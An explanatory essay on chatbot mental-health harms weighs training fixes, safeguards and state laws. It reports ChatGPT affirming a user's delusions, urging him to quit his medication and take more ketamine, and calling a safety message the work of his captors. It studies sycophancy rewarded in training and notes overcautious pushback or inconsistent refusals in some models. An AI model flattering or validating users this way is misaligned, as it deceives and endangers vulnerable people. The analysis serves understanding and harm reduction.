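# Chatbot Harms: Can Technical Fixes Keep Pace, or Must Regulation Lead?

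## The harms and the two positions

A chatbot is a program that converses in ordinary language. General-purpose chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini run on large language models, which learn from vast amounts of text to produce likely continuations. People use them for spreadsheets and computer code, but also talk to them about loneliness, strange ideas and suicidal thoughts, and some of the replies make matters worse. Since 2025 clinicians, companies and lawmakers have argued over the remedy. One camp wants developers to correct the models in training, arguing that regulators work too slowly. The other doubts that developers will do so reliably until the law changes their incentives.

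The New York Times' *They Asked an A.I. Chatbot Questions. The Answers Sent Them Spiraling* (2025) describes the case of Eugene Torres, a 42-year-old accountant in Manhattan who had used ChatGPT since 2024 for financial spreadsheets and legal advice. In May 2025, after a difficult breakup, he asked it about the simulation theory, the idea that people live in a digital copy of the world. ChatGPT encouraged the idea and told him he had a special part in it, and for about a week he believed he was trapped in a false universe. He asked how to escape and listed the drugs he was taking. ChatGPT advised him to give up his sleeping pills and anti-anxiety medication, take more ketamine and keep away from other people, and he followed the advice. When he asked whether he could fly from the top of a 19-storey building if he fully believed he could, ChatGPT answered that he would not fall.

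Torres survived. He and his mother said that he had no history of mental illness that might cause a break with reality. He kept going to work that week and using the same chatbot for office tasks. About five days in, he wrote that a message telling him to get mental help had appeared and then vanished, and ChatGPT told him the message was the work of the forces he believed were holding him captive. If he described it correctly, a safeguard outside the model activated while the model continued to reinforce his delusion. Gruber (2025), a technology blogger, objected that the article showed ChatGPT reinforcing Torres's delusions but did not show that it caused them, and no single case can settle that dispute.

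### Three kinds of harm

Torres's case is mainly one of delusion reinforcement, in which a chatbot treats a delusional belief as true or adds to it. This is often called "AI psychosis", but James MacCabe, who studies psychosis at King's College London, says in *Chatbots Can Trigger a Mental Health Crisis* (Hart, 2025) that "psychosis" is probably the wrong word, because the reported cases involve mostly delusions and not the hallucinations and disordered thinking that usually come with them. Delusion reinforcement is one form of harmful validation, in which a chatbot agrees with or praises a belief or plan that damages the user or others. The user doesn't have to be deluded. *The Complexities of Governing Mental Health AI* (Stanford Institute for Human-Centered AI, 2026), a summary of a workshop with clinicians, developers and policymakers, gives the example of obsessive-compulsive disorder,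 in which constant reassurance can strengthen the compulsion.

Another harm is a poor response to distress, where a person is in crisis, perhaps thinking of suicide, and the chatbot misses the signs, supplies dangerous information or does not point them towards help. The last harm is emotional reliance, an attachment to a chatbot that displaces a person's relationships or obligations, or harms their wellbeing. The New York Times describes a 29-year-old mother who spent hours a day using ChatGPT to talk to what she believed was a spirit, and who came to regard that spirit, rather than her husband, as her true partner.

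The distinction matters in practice because a developer has to train for each harm separately. In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI says it wants ChatGPT to direct suicidal users to crisis lines, answer deluded users with empathy but without affirming their delusions, and encourage users attached to the chatbot to spend time with people. Such conversations are a very small share of an enormous total. Before October 2025, OpenAI's standard safety tests for new models covered suicide and self-harm but not emotional reliance or other mental health emergencies.

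A chatbot can also respond well in one respect and badly in another. Alexander Taylor, a 35-year-old with diagnoses of bipolar disorder and schizophrenia, fell in love with an entity he called Juliet, and ChatGPT's replies assured him that she could hear him. While waiting for the police outside his father's home, he wrote to ChatGPT that he was dying that day, and it offered crisis counselling resources. When the officers arrived, he charged at them with a knife and they shot him dead. ChatGPT would probably have passed a test that scored only its last reply.

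### Why training can reward agreement

Developers build a chatbot in stages, which OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes for ChatGPT. They start with a base model, trained to predict what comes next in a large amount of text. They then train it further on examples of ideal answers, written by people or by existing models. In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to a prompt, reward signals score them, and the developer adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. OpenAI's signals reflect whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it.

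Some of this scoring falls to a reward model, an automated rater that learns to imitate human ones. People compare two answers and pick the better, and the reward model learns to give each answer a score, r, that predicts their choices. In the usual formula, the Bradley-Terry model, the probability that answer A wins against answer B depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

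Truth enters this formula only through the raters. If they favour answers that share the user's opinion, agreement earns a higher score, and they do seem to favour such answers. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma and colleagues, 2023), as summarised in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), found that people were more likely to prefer responses that matched a user's views. A rater may find the agreeable answer kinder, or may share the user's mistake. The resulting tendency to tell users what they want to hear, at the expense of truth or their interests, is called sycophancy.

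Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when the last stage of training makes sycophancy worse. When a user holds a false belief, a model can give answers that agree with it or answers that correct it. A little training on the reward makes agreement more common if the agreeing answers have the higher average reward, and rarer if the correcting answers do. (Under heavy training the averages may not predict the result, because a few agreeing answers with extreme scores may dominate.) To measure how often the reward favours agreement, they took factual questions to which a user had attached a wrong answer, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each, and scored them with publicly available reward models. Agreement had the higher average on roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts. They then had the reward model pick the best of several replies.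 As the number of candidates grew, sycophancy rose on those prompts and fell on the ones where correction had the higher average.

Training amplifies whatever lean the ratings contain, so using ratings doesn't inevitably make a chatbot flatter users. The 30 to 40% figure comes from quiz questions and can't be assumed to apply to a man who thinks he lives in a simulation. But the lean toward agreement is hard to remove even in simple cases. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested current reward models, and all of them favored users' wrong answers more than 24% of the time, with one doing so 63% of the time. The correction it tried could not reduce agreement with wrong answers without also reducing agreement with right ones or introducing some other drawback.

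After an update reached all users on 25 April 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4o model flattered them, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

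It is less obvious why agreement should be dangerous to a sensible adult. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) simulated this in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*. A simulated user begins undecided between a true claim and a false one. In each round she voices an opinion, the chatbot offers a piece of evidence, and she revises her belief exactly as probability theory prescribes. An impartial chatbot picks its evidence at random. A sycophantic one picks or invents whatever best supports what she has just said, so her next opinion tends to be a firmer version of the last. The researchers ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy and counted the users who became at least 99% sure of the false claim. Almost none did with an impartial chatbot. The share was significantly higher when the chatbot was sycophantic in only a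 tenth of its replies, and it reached half when the chatbot was always sycophantic.

Restricting the chatbot to true statements reduced the damage but did not end it, because carefully selected truths can still cause harm. Warning the user did not remove the danger either, which suggests that a disclaimer at the bottom of the screen is a weak remedy. The simulated user has perfect logic and no illness or breakup, so the model shows that the mechanism can work, but not how often it does.

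### One name, many versions

ChatGPT is a product whose underlying model keeps changing. In the year after GPT-4o's launch in May 2024, OpenAI released five major updates to its personality and helpfulness, each with new training, all under the same name. Torres's bad week came in May 2025, after OpenAI had withdrawn the worst update and restored an earlier version that it considered more balanced, so the withdrawal had evidently not removed the tendency.

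The same holds for GPT-5, the successor. OpenAI's addendum to the model's safety documentation compares the versions of 15 August and 3 October 2025 on deliberately difficult conversations about mental health. The August version scored 0.273 and the October version 0.926, where 1 would be full compliance with the company's policy. A researcher who tested "GPT-5" in August could have published an accurate finding about a version that most users no longer used. Participants in the Stanford workshop recognised that safety research on general-purpose chatbots goes out of date quickly because the models change quickly.

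### Who holds which position

Alison Darcy, who founded the therapy chatbot Woebot, thinks regulators are too slow. Woebot shut down in mid-2025, and Darcy told Aguilar (2025), in *What a therapy bot shutdown says about AI regulation*, that the cost and challenge of meeting the requirements of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had ended it. The FDA reviews medical devices before they go on sale, and in STAT's *Why a pioneering therapy chatbot shut down* (2025) Darcy complains that AI moves faster than the agency can regulate it. According to this argument, if a new version of a chatbot replaces the old one before the review ends, the people who train the new version have to make it safe. OpenAI's practice fits this view, although its account of that practice takes no position on regulation. The company defines a harm, measures it, has outside clinicians check the definitions, retrains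 the model and measures again. Experts who spoke to Hart in August 2025 also thought formal regulation might be premature, but insisted that companies hold themselves to a higher standard.

A related argument concerns liability rather than speed. In Transformer's *Less liability could solve the AI chatbot suicide problem*, law professor Jess Miers and her student Ray Yeh warn that heavy-handed legislation could derail support that helps many people who are unwell but not in crisis. Techdirt's *More Liability Will Make AI Chatbots Worse At Preventing Suicide* summarizes their proposal as reducing providers' liability.

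On the other side, Dignum, Ericson and Tucker (2025), in *AI Chatbots Are Not Therapists. Reducing Harm Requires Regulation*, argue that human-like design has made chatbots popular, so their makers have little incentive to give it up. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, made the commercial point more harshly, telling The New York Times that to a corporation, a person slowly going insane looks like "an additional monthly user". Dignum, Ericson and Tucker want binding rules on what companies may build, market and deploy. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It’s Time for Accountability* (2026) likewise prefers legal duties to voluntary commitments.

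Several people hold parts of both positions. Nicholas Jacobson, who studies AI and mental health care at Dartmouth College, told The New York Times that the FDA "wasn't built for these types of tools". In Axios' *Tech firms, states look to rein in AI chatbots' mental health advice*, Jacobson said that Illinois "squashes development" by banning AI from providing mental health services directly. But Jacobson also said that the present rules give the leading companies no incentive to make their chatbots safe for this use, and that the job would need "some new oversight institution". Jacobson's objections to the FDA's regulatory tools and to outright bans are compatible with support for outside oversight.

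Technology companies do not all oppose legislation. McQue (2026), in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*, reports that technology firms are helping to draft state rules while seeking exemptions for some of their key products. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, written for a technology policy think tank, accepts transparency rules and targeted safeguards but opposes blanket bans, and fears that the nearly 100 state bills so far will create a patchwork of laws. App developers, policymakers and mental health advocates also criticized the patchwork of state laws, telling the Associated Press in a story carried by Fortune (2025) that it was not enough to protect users.

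### Speed, motive and checking

Much of the disagreement comes from treating three questions as one: who can act fastest, who has reason to act, and who can check the result. Darcy answers the first question, and Dignum and colleagues answer the second, so both could be right.

Developers can fix a chatbot far faster than any agency can. When the April 2025 update went wrong, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday night, then began restoring the old version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. But a law can require the developer to make the repair and leave the method open. The developers' speed is therefore a much better argument against reviewing every version before release than against imposing a duty to repair.

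The same episode is mixed evidence about whether companies have a motive to prevent harm. OpenAI released the update because the users who tried it liked it, although some of its expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. It reversed course within days, so it plainly had some reason to act once the failure was visible. A delusion that grows in one person's private conversation is far harder to see, and it may look like success in the usage figures. Torres, for example, was chatting for up to 16 hours a day. The Stanford workshop summary calls business models that maximise engagement "structurally at odds" with healthy use.

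Both camps neglect the question of independent checking more often than any other. The companies hold most of the conversations that would show how often chatbots do harm, and to whom, and the workshop found no meaningful structure for sharing them with independent researchers or regulators. Drawing on experience as a co-founder of Twitter's machine-learning ethics team, Belli (2026) writes in *AI Chatbots Need the Guardrails Social Media Never Got* that social media companies let outside researchers see internal data but could withdraw access at any time where no law required it. Stanford researchers recommend independent evaluators and access to the models for auditors, and add that developers could adopt these measures voluntarily. For now, outsiders often depend on users to share their conversations. The New York Times could examine what ChatGPT wrote to Torres because he handed over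 the transcript, which ran to more than 2,000 pages for a single week.

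## What developers can change

A developer reading Eugene Torres's transcript would find three ways to intervene. A training-based fix would retrain the model so that it stops agreeing with him. A system-level safeguard would add protection around the model, such as a classifier, a small program that scans conversations for signs of risk. Product design covers who may open an account, how long a session runs and who else learns of a crisis, and changing it could stop people from chatting for 16 hours a day without interruption. People call all of these "technical fixes", but they differ in how fast a company can ship them, what they miss and which users they disrupt by mistake.

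### Retraining the model

Before a company can train a model to answer better, it has to write down what a better answer is. OpenAI does this in its *Model Spec* (2025), a long public document of rules and sample replies. The *Model Spec* forbids the model to encourage self-harm, delusions or mania, and gives this rule "root" status, so neither users nor outside developers can override it.

The sample replies depend on the details of what the user says. If a user says that television newscasters can read his thoughts, the model should mention that minds find patterns in coincidences and ask whether the newscasters ever failed to match what he was thinking. If he adds that this is starting to stress him and asks why they might be targeting him, OpenAI marks the same reply as flawed because it ignores his distress. The better reply suggests talking to a clinician or someone he trusts and gives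 a crisis line. If another user has not slept for two nights, feels close to universal truths and wants the cheapest flight to Iceland tomorrow, the model should encourage rest and leave out the flights.

OpenAI turns such rules into behaviour through a five-step cycle of defining a harm, measuring it, consulting clinicians, retraining and measuring again. The first step produces "taxonomies", detailed guides to identifying sensitive conversations and telling good replies from bad ones. The guide on emotional reliance has to distinguish people who enjoy the chatbot from people who neglect their friends for it. The company measures harms using test conversations, real usage data and user research. More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors took part in the 2025 round. Some wrote ideal replies to mental health prompts, and others rated the replies of different models.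 The raters disagreed about whether a reply was acceptable in roughly a quarter of cases, so even a model that always met OpenAI's standard would give replies that some clinicians reject.

A model can violate the Spec by flatly refusing, for example by telling a user who says he might kill himself that the subject is uncomfortable. Older safety training is poorly suited to this standard because it taught models either to comply or to refuse. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes the method that OpenAI adopted for GPT-5 instead. In its example of the old weakness, an earlier model, o3, received two requests for the same technical details about igniting fireworks material from a distance. It answered the neutrally worded request in full and refused the one that sounded more sinister, although the answer would have been equally dangerous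 in both cases.

Safe-completion training therefore judges the answer. In the first stage, OpenAI gives a model the prompt together with the relevant policy and has it reason about the policy before answering. A second model discards the unsafe answers. OpenAI trains the new model on the rest but leaves the policy text out of the prompt, so the model has to learn the policy and cannot simply look it up. It learns to choose among a full answer, a partial answer without the dangerous detail, and a refusal that explains itself and offers an alternative. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, automated raters score each answer from 0 to 1 for helpfulness (h) and for safety (s), and the reward is the product:

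r = h × s

Helpfulness includes serving the user's underlying wellbeing, so an answer can score well without granting the request. In the sleepless traveller's case, using invented scores, a list of cheap flights might get 0.9 for helpfulness but only 0.1 for safety, which multiply to a reward of 0.09. A curt refusal might get 0.1 for helpfulness and 1.0 for safety, for a reward of 0.1. A reply that acknowledges his excitement, mentions his lack of sleep and suggests talking to a friend might get 0.7 and 1.0, for a reward of 0.7. Training would make replies like this more common.

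The formula protects only against harms listed in the policy. If the safety rater has no rule against encouraging a manic plan, an encouraging answer gets full marks for safety, and its pleasantness counts in its favour. OpenAI ran into a similar problem. Its *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) gives the hypothetical example of a user who says he can drive around the clock because he realised he was invincible after two nights without sleep. OpenAI conceded that ChatGPT might miss the danger, or take the remark for play and reinforce it by exploring the idea. The default model was already GPT-5, which had safe-completion training. Yuan and colleagues' tests of that method are weak evidence about how it works for people in distress. They used about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users, more than half of them about illicit wrongdoing, and the other topics they list are erotic content,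 hate speech and private data.

Retraining takes weeks. OpenAI described the invincible driver on 26 August 2025 and promised an update. It released one on 3 October, according to its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), and made the rule on delusions and mania explicit in the public Spec on 27 October. The work is also expensive. In *How Can Chatbots Be Made Safe for Psychiatric Patients* (Frances, 2025), the software engineer Justin Angel guessed that making a commercial chatbot safe and effective would take at least 100 engineers, researchers and clinicians and more than $100 million. He gave no breakdown, so the figure is only a rough guide. Angel also said that models trained to disagree politely on some topics will disagree, where appropriate, on others, but that no method removes sycophancy completely.

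Anthropic trains Claude for the same situations. *Protecting the well-being of our users*, from December 2025, describes rewarding Claude for appropriate answers, judged partly by people's feedback and partly by Anthropic's own ideas about Claude's character. Anthropic trained one model, Haiku 4.5, to push back more, and in testing the pushback sometimes felt excessive. It reduced the pushback in Opus 4.5, which then did worse than Haiku 4.5 at changing course when continuing conversations that an older Claude model had handled, some of them perhaps sycophantically. Anthropic thinks there is a trade-off between warmth and resistance to sycophancy. In 2026 it added training data on relationship advice for Opus 4.7. It reported that the model was half as sycophantic as Opus 4.6 on that subject and had improved on other subjects too, which fits Angel's remark about disagreement carrying over.

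OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* names five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI wants models to use good judgement where their instructions run out. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes the part most relevant to sycophancy. The model should approach questions objectively by default. A user may ask it to argue one side, but it should not infer that request from what it thinks the user wants to hear. Constantin's *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026) notes that the new sections also cover how to use past chats and support people's own choices.

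Supporting people's choices can conflict with protecting them. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage in which OpenAI faults both a model that chases immediate approval and one that privately decides what a person "really" wants. If a user is about to send an angry email, the model may point out that he could regret it but should then leave the decision to him. That advice is harder to apply to someone in a manic episode, who may later disagree strongly with what they plan now. Mowshowitz, a commentator on AI, judges the new Spec broadly similar to the old one and complains that many of its new examples have obvious answers, which teach little about difficult cases.

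OpenAI also dropped most of its detailed style rules so that style can follow each user's preferences. Anthropic's experience suggests a risk in this, since many people prefer a warm model, and a warmer model may also agree with them more. OpenAI concedes that its models do not yet fully follow the Spec.

### Building protection around the model

The system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before every conversation, is the fastest tool that leaves the model unchanged. OpenAI changed its system prompt overnight in April 2025. Anthropic puts guidance on sensitive conversations into Claude's prompt, but leaves the prompt out when it tests replies about suicide, to see how the model behaves without that guidance.

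Developers can run classifiers during conversations. OpenAI uses them to block replies that break its rules, with stricter protection for minors and logged-out users. It also moves sensitive conversations to safer models. If a user appears to be planning to hurt someone else, a small team reads the conversation and can ban the account or, when the threat is imminent, alert the police. As of August 2025, OpenAI did not report self-harm cases to the police, to protect users' privacy. Anthropic's classifier triggers a banner with helplines from its partner ThroughLine, which covers more than 170 countries. The banner can also appear for fiction about suicide and, under Anthropic's protocol on suicide and self-harm, for people who want to help someone else.

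Because crises are rare, false alarms are hard to avoid. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.01% of messages, or 100 in a million, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. A classifier that caught 90 of those 100 and wrongly flagged 1% of the others would raise about 10,000 false alarms, more than 100 for every real case it caught. A higher threshold would prevent most of those false alarms but miss more people in trouble. OpenAI accepts some false positives for this reason, but some content has still got past its blocks because the classifier underestimated how serious it was.

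The number of false alarms a company can tolerate depends on what each one does to the user. A novelist wrongly shown a helpline banner loses almost nothing, but an adult whom the software mistakes for a child may have to provide a selfie or an identity document. OpenAI introduced age-prediction software in January 2026. Engadget's *OpenAI is launching age prediction for ChatGPT accounts* lists the signals it uses, including the account's age and the user's active hours and stated age. Accounts that seem to belong to minors are moved to ChatGPT for Teens, a version with extra protections. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reported on adults stuck in that version.

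According to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, the age estimate can also change later, moving an account into the teen version even after its owner has used the adult one. An outside company, Persona, checks proof-of-age documents and deletes them within seven days, and OpenAI stops estimating the age of anyone who has passed the check. When the system mistakes a teenager for an adult, the error is less likely to be reported because the teenager has no reason to complain. Sorting users correctly also helps only to the extent that the teen version is safe. Bonifacic (2026), in *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*, reports that the advocacy group Common Sense Media found that version failing in five key areas.

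System-level safeguards may not carry over when another company builds a product on the same model. Anthropic's protocol places automatic detection in its own consumer app, so people who use another company's companion chatbot built on Claude can't count on seeing the banner. In 2026, Transluce, an AI evaluator, obtained special access to study such differences between the versions developers use and the apps the public uses.

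A classifier that reads only one conversation cannot take earlier ones into account. To address this, OpenAI announced safety summaries in *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026). When a conversation contains signs of a serious risk, a model trained for safety reasoning writes a short, factual note about them. ChatGPT can use the note in later conversations, but only when it is relevant to a serious safety concern. OpenAI keeps the notes for a limited but unspecified time, separately from the memory that personalises ordinary answers. Psychiatrists and psychologists advised on when to write a note, how much of the past it should cover and how long it should stay relevant. OpenAI also had to train ChatGPT to use the notes, so this safeguard depends partly on retraining.

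The notes cover suicide, self-harm and harm to others, but not delusions or emotional reliance. A false belief that grows over weeks of separate chats would presumably leave no note until the user mentioned hurting himself or someone else. False alarms also last longer than with a banner, because a mistaken note can affect later conversations for as long as OpenAI keeps it. OpenAI scored the notes somewhat lower on factual accuracy than on relevance. In everyday chats, its tests found no meaningful preference between replies with and without the notes.

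KIberblick's German article *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) describes two rules in the new Spec that matter for such notes. The model should separate what a user said from what it inferred, and it should answer fully and correctly when users ask how it used earlier context. If OpenAI applies the second rule to safety summaries, users could find out that an old conversation has made the model more cautious in a new one.

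OpenAI wrote in August 2025 that it was researching how to keep ChatGPT's behaviour safe across several conversations, and it announced the summaries almost nine months later. A new system prompt takes hours, but a safeguard the company must first invent can take longer than retraining did.

### Changing the product

Some protections work without interpreting what a user writes. ChatGPT suggests a break during very long sessions, and a simple timer could trigger that suggestion. It would have gone off during Torres's days of up to 16 hours, but it would also go off during a programmer's long day before a deadline, and both could ignore it. A hard limit on session length would be harder to ignore, but it might cut off someone in the middle of a crisis. In the 2025 Spec, OpenAI tells the model never to quit a conversation about mental health, but a timer that closed the chat would end that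 conversation anyway.

Parental controls involve another person in a teenager's chatbot use. According to TestingCatalog, ChatGPT's version lets parents and teenagers link their accounts, and parents can then limit sessions by setting quiet hours, manage features such as memory and receive alerts in certain high-risk situations. The controls work only if a parent sets them up, and a mistaken alert takes away some of the teenager's privacy at home. These controls would not have helped Torres or Alexander Taylor, who were adults. For users like them, OpenAI said in 2025 that it was considering letting people name a trusted contact in advance, whom ChatGPT could approach in severe cases.

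Anthropic bars under-18s from Claude.ai. Users confirm their age when they open an account. If someone later mentions being younger, a classifier flags the conversation for review, and Anthropic disables the account once it has confirmed that the user is a minor. In December 2025 it was developing another classifier to detect less obvious signs that a user is under 18. The rule is simple to announce, and Anthropic doesn't have to design a version for teenagers. But it excludes minors who would have used Claude harmlessly for homework, and a 15-year-old who lies about their age and gives no sign of it still gets the adult product. OpenAI admits teenagers and tries to recognise them, so its mistakes affect adults more.

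### A warning that arrives in pieces

In the hardest cases, no single message is alarming. Anthropic's post about grants for wellbeing research gives the example of a user who wants to lose weight. Advice to eat a balanced diet and exercise is reasonable unless the user has shown a history of disordered eating. OpenAI's 2025 Spec has a starker example, in which a user writes in one message that he has lost his job, can't pay his rent and wants to know where to buy rope. The model should respond to the danger without telling him where to buy it.

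Suppose the same man spreads this over a week. On Monday he tells ChatGPT about the job and the rent, says his family would manage better without him, and then spends an hour on job applications. On Thursday he opens a new chat and asks which shops nearby sell rope.

If he had written all this in one conversation, a well-trained model should have connected the two remarks. But OpenAI found that its safety training can weaken as a conversation grows, so ChatGPT may point to a hotline when a user first mentions suicide and break its own rules many messages later. A model also tends to stay consistent with what it has already written. Anthropic uses this tendency in a stress test called prefilling, in which a new Claude model continues a real conversation from an older Claude model as if it had written the earlier replies itself. Anthropic compares this to steering a ship that is already moving.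 On Thursday, however, he starts a new conversation, and without some record of Monday, even an excellent model has only a question about rope to go on.

If a user hints at distress on Monday and asks where to buy rope on Thursday, a classifier that reads only Thursday's message has no reason to flag it. A safety summary could supply the missing context, but only if four steps succeed. The system must detect Monday's hint, still have the note on Thursday, treat it as relevant to a shopping question, and produce a careful answer. If each step worked nine times in ten, independently of the others, all four would succeed about 66% of the time. OpenAI reports that the summaries make safe replies more common in its tests of such cases. But many people who have a bad Monday and need rope on Thursday want it for an ordinary purpose, such as tying a mattress to a car. If the chatbot gave all of them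 a crisis script, some might learn to keep their troubles to themselves.

Product design adds little here. Both chats are too short to trigger a break reminder, and the man is too old for parental controls or an age limit. A trusted contact might help if he had named one beforehand and the system recognised the danger, which depends on the same chain.

If he had instead gradually come to believe between Monday and Thursday that he lived in a simulation, there would probably be no summary. His protection would then depend mostly on how reliably the model had learned to stop agreeing with him.

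### How agreement misleads a rational user

The simulation by Chandra and colleagues, in which flattery can lead a perfectly logical user into a false belief, also helps show how much reducing sycophancy would help, even without eliminating it. In their example, vaccines are safe, but the user starts out 50% convinced that they are dangerous. If she is 60% convinced, she says they are dangerous 60% of the time. The chatbot's evidence can be thought of as the day's two headlines, each of which is alarming with probability 3/5 if vaccines are dangerous and 2/5 if they are safe. The chatbot reports one of them, sycophantically with probability π and otherwise impartially. The user updates her belief by Bayes' rule, assuming that the chatbot is always impartial.

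If q is her belief that vaccines are dangerous, an alarming headline changes it to

q′ = 0.6q / (0.6q + 0.4(1 − q))

Each alarming headline multiplies her odds by 1.5, and each reassuring one multiplies them by two thirds. Suppose π is 1 and her first remark happens to be a worry about the flu shot. The chatbot answers with an alarming headline, and her belief rises from 50% to 60%, which makes her more likely to voice the worry again. If she keeps voicing it, the next two headlines raise her belief to 69% and then 77%. Once she has heard twelve more alarming headlines than reassuring ones, her belief passes 99%, the researchers' threshold for a catastrophic spiral. The chatbot isn't trying to persuade her that vaccines are dangerous. If she had begun with a hopeful remark, it would probably have led her to the truth in the same way.

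To test whether agreement, and not just false headlines, caused the delusions, Chandra and colleagues also simulated a chatbot that invents headlines at random, regardless of what the user says. Some users still became deluded, but significantly fewer at every level of π above zero.

Forbidding false statements helps only partly, as the model's settings show. In the model, vaccines are safe, so a random true headline is alarming 40% of the time. A sycophantic chatbot that may report only truths can choose between two headlines, and at least one is alarming 64% of the time (1 − 0.6²). When the user voices worry, the chatbot can therefore usually feed it without lying, whereas an impartial chatbot would usually calm her. The restriction still favors the truth to some extent, because when she voices confidence, the chatbot can find a true reassuring headline 84% of the time (1 − 0.4²). Even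 when a truthful chatbot flatters in only a tenth of its replies, spirals remain significantly more common than with an impartial one.

The other remedy is to warn the user. Chandra and colleagues gave her full knowledge of how a sycophantic chatbot chooses its replies, but not of how often this one does so. She starts with every value of π equally likely and revises her beliefs about vaccines and about the chatbot together:

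P(claim, π | reply) ∝ P(reply | claim, π) × P(claim, π)

If the headlines match a warned user's remarks too neatly, she concludes that the chatbot is flattering her and gives them less weight. This makes spirals much rarer at every level of sycophancy, π. They are still significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot when π is between 0.1 and 0.5, but become less common as π rises above about 0.6, because heavy flattery is easy to detect. In this model, a partial training fix could therefore leave a warned user less safe, because she might partly trust a chatbot whose flattery she would otherwise have detected. As a rough guide to actual levels, Chandra and colleagues cite a 2025 measurement that put leading models at 50 to 70%.

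Combining the remedies also leaves some of the risk in place. When the chatbot was truthful and the user had been warned, spirals were rarer than among unwarned users, but they became more common as π rose and were significantly above the impartial level from 0.2 upwards. Warned users were at greater risk from a truthful flatterer than from a lying one, probably because selective truths are harder to detect. Chandra and colleagues conclude that developers should reduce sycophancy directly, which mostly means changing how they train their models. However, their simulated user hears only from the chatbot. A friend or doctor who brought her evidence without selecting it to please her would weaken the feedback loop, which is another reason for a chatbot to encourage users to talk to other people.

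## What regulation can mean

Alison Darcy's complaint about the FDA concerns a different kind of law from the binding rules that Dignum and colleagues demand. Darcy objects to review before sale, which most of the chatbot laws that American states have passed since 2025 do not require. These laws forbid certain conduct, require a notice or a procedure, or let injured people sue. A developer that complies can release a new model every week without asking permission.

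### Approval and bans

Premarket approval means that a regulator must review a product before anyone may sell it. Brookings' *Why AI companions need public health regulation, not tech oversight* (2025) says that the FDA's process, including the required testing, takes about nine years for drugs and seven for medical devices. The commentary treats AI companions as a public health threat, but its proposed remedies are to ban minors' access and end addictive features. A legislature could enact both without requiring a review of each new model.

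A ban on a use forbids one application of a technology but leaves the technology on sale. In 2025 Illinois banned AI systems from any therapeutic communication with clients in therapy settings, according to Manatt's *New York’s Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect* (2025). Nevada forbids companies from offering or advertising an AI system as a provider of professional mental health care. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*, count at least eight state laws that deal only with mental health bots, but some are much milder than a ban. Tennessee's law forbids AI systems from presenting themselves as licensed mental health professionals, according to Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026). A company could comply mainly by changing how its chatbot describes itself.

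Bans of this kind depend on what counts as therapy. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Chatbot Definitional Approaches* (2026), a chart from a nonprofit that works on data protection, sorts state measures by the test they use. The Illinois test is whether the AI provides a service that requires a licensed professional. Alabama and Oklahoma bills cover systems designed or modified to provide counselling, which would probably exclude ChatGPT. Pennsylvania and Louisiana bills cover systems that talk like a therapist and lead users to reasonably believe they are receiving treatment, which could describe ChatGPT only in some conversations. The Stanford HAI workshop summary warns that a ban on AI in psychotherapy may push people towards general-purpose chatbots. For example, an Illinois resident might lose an app built for therapy and confide in ChatGPT instead.

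Connecticut chose a conditional ban. From 2027, nobody may offer minors a companion chatbot if it is reasonably foreseeable that the chatbot is capable of certain harmful interactions. Because a language model can produce almost any sentence, developers may find it hard to rule out those interactions. California's legislature passed a similar bill, AB 1064, in 2025, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* (2025), Newsom feared that it could "unintentionally lead to a total ban" on such products for minors.

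### Notices and crisis protocols

New York's first companion law, in force since November 2025, requires less. AGORA's *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* (2025) reproduces the text. An operator must make reasonable efforts to detect expressions of suicidal thoughts or self-harm and refer those users to a crisis service. It must also tell users that they are not talking to a human, both at the start of an interaction (though it need not do this more than once a day) and at least every three hours while the interaction continues. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

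The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), which has applied since 1 January 2026, requires operators to have and publish a similar crisis protocol, but requires a notice to adults only where a reasonable person would be misled into thinking the chatbot was human. Every three hours, operators must remind users they know to be minors to take a break. From July 2027, operators must also report each year how many times they referred someone to a crisis service. That number will be hard to interpret, because a low count could mean that few users were in crisis or that the detector missed them, and a high count could consist largely of false alarms.

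These duties would have done little for Eugene Torres. On a day when he used ChatGPT for 16 hours, he would have seen New York's notice at the start and five more times. But his problem was more that he believed what ChatGPT told him than that he mistook it for a person. A notice that a chatbot isn't human is also far less informative than the warning Chandra and colleagues gave their simulated users. The crisis protocol might not have helped either, because software that screens for suicidal thoughts could easily miss a question about flying.

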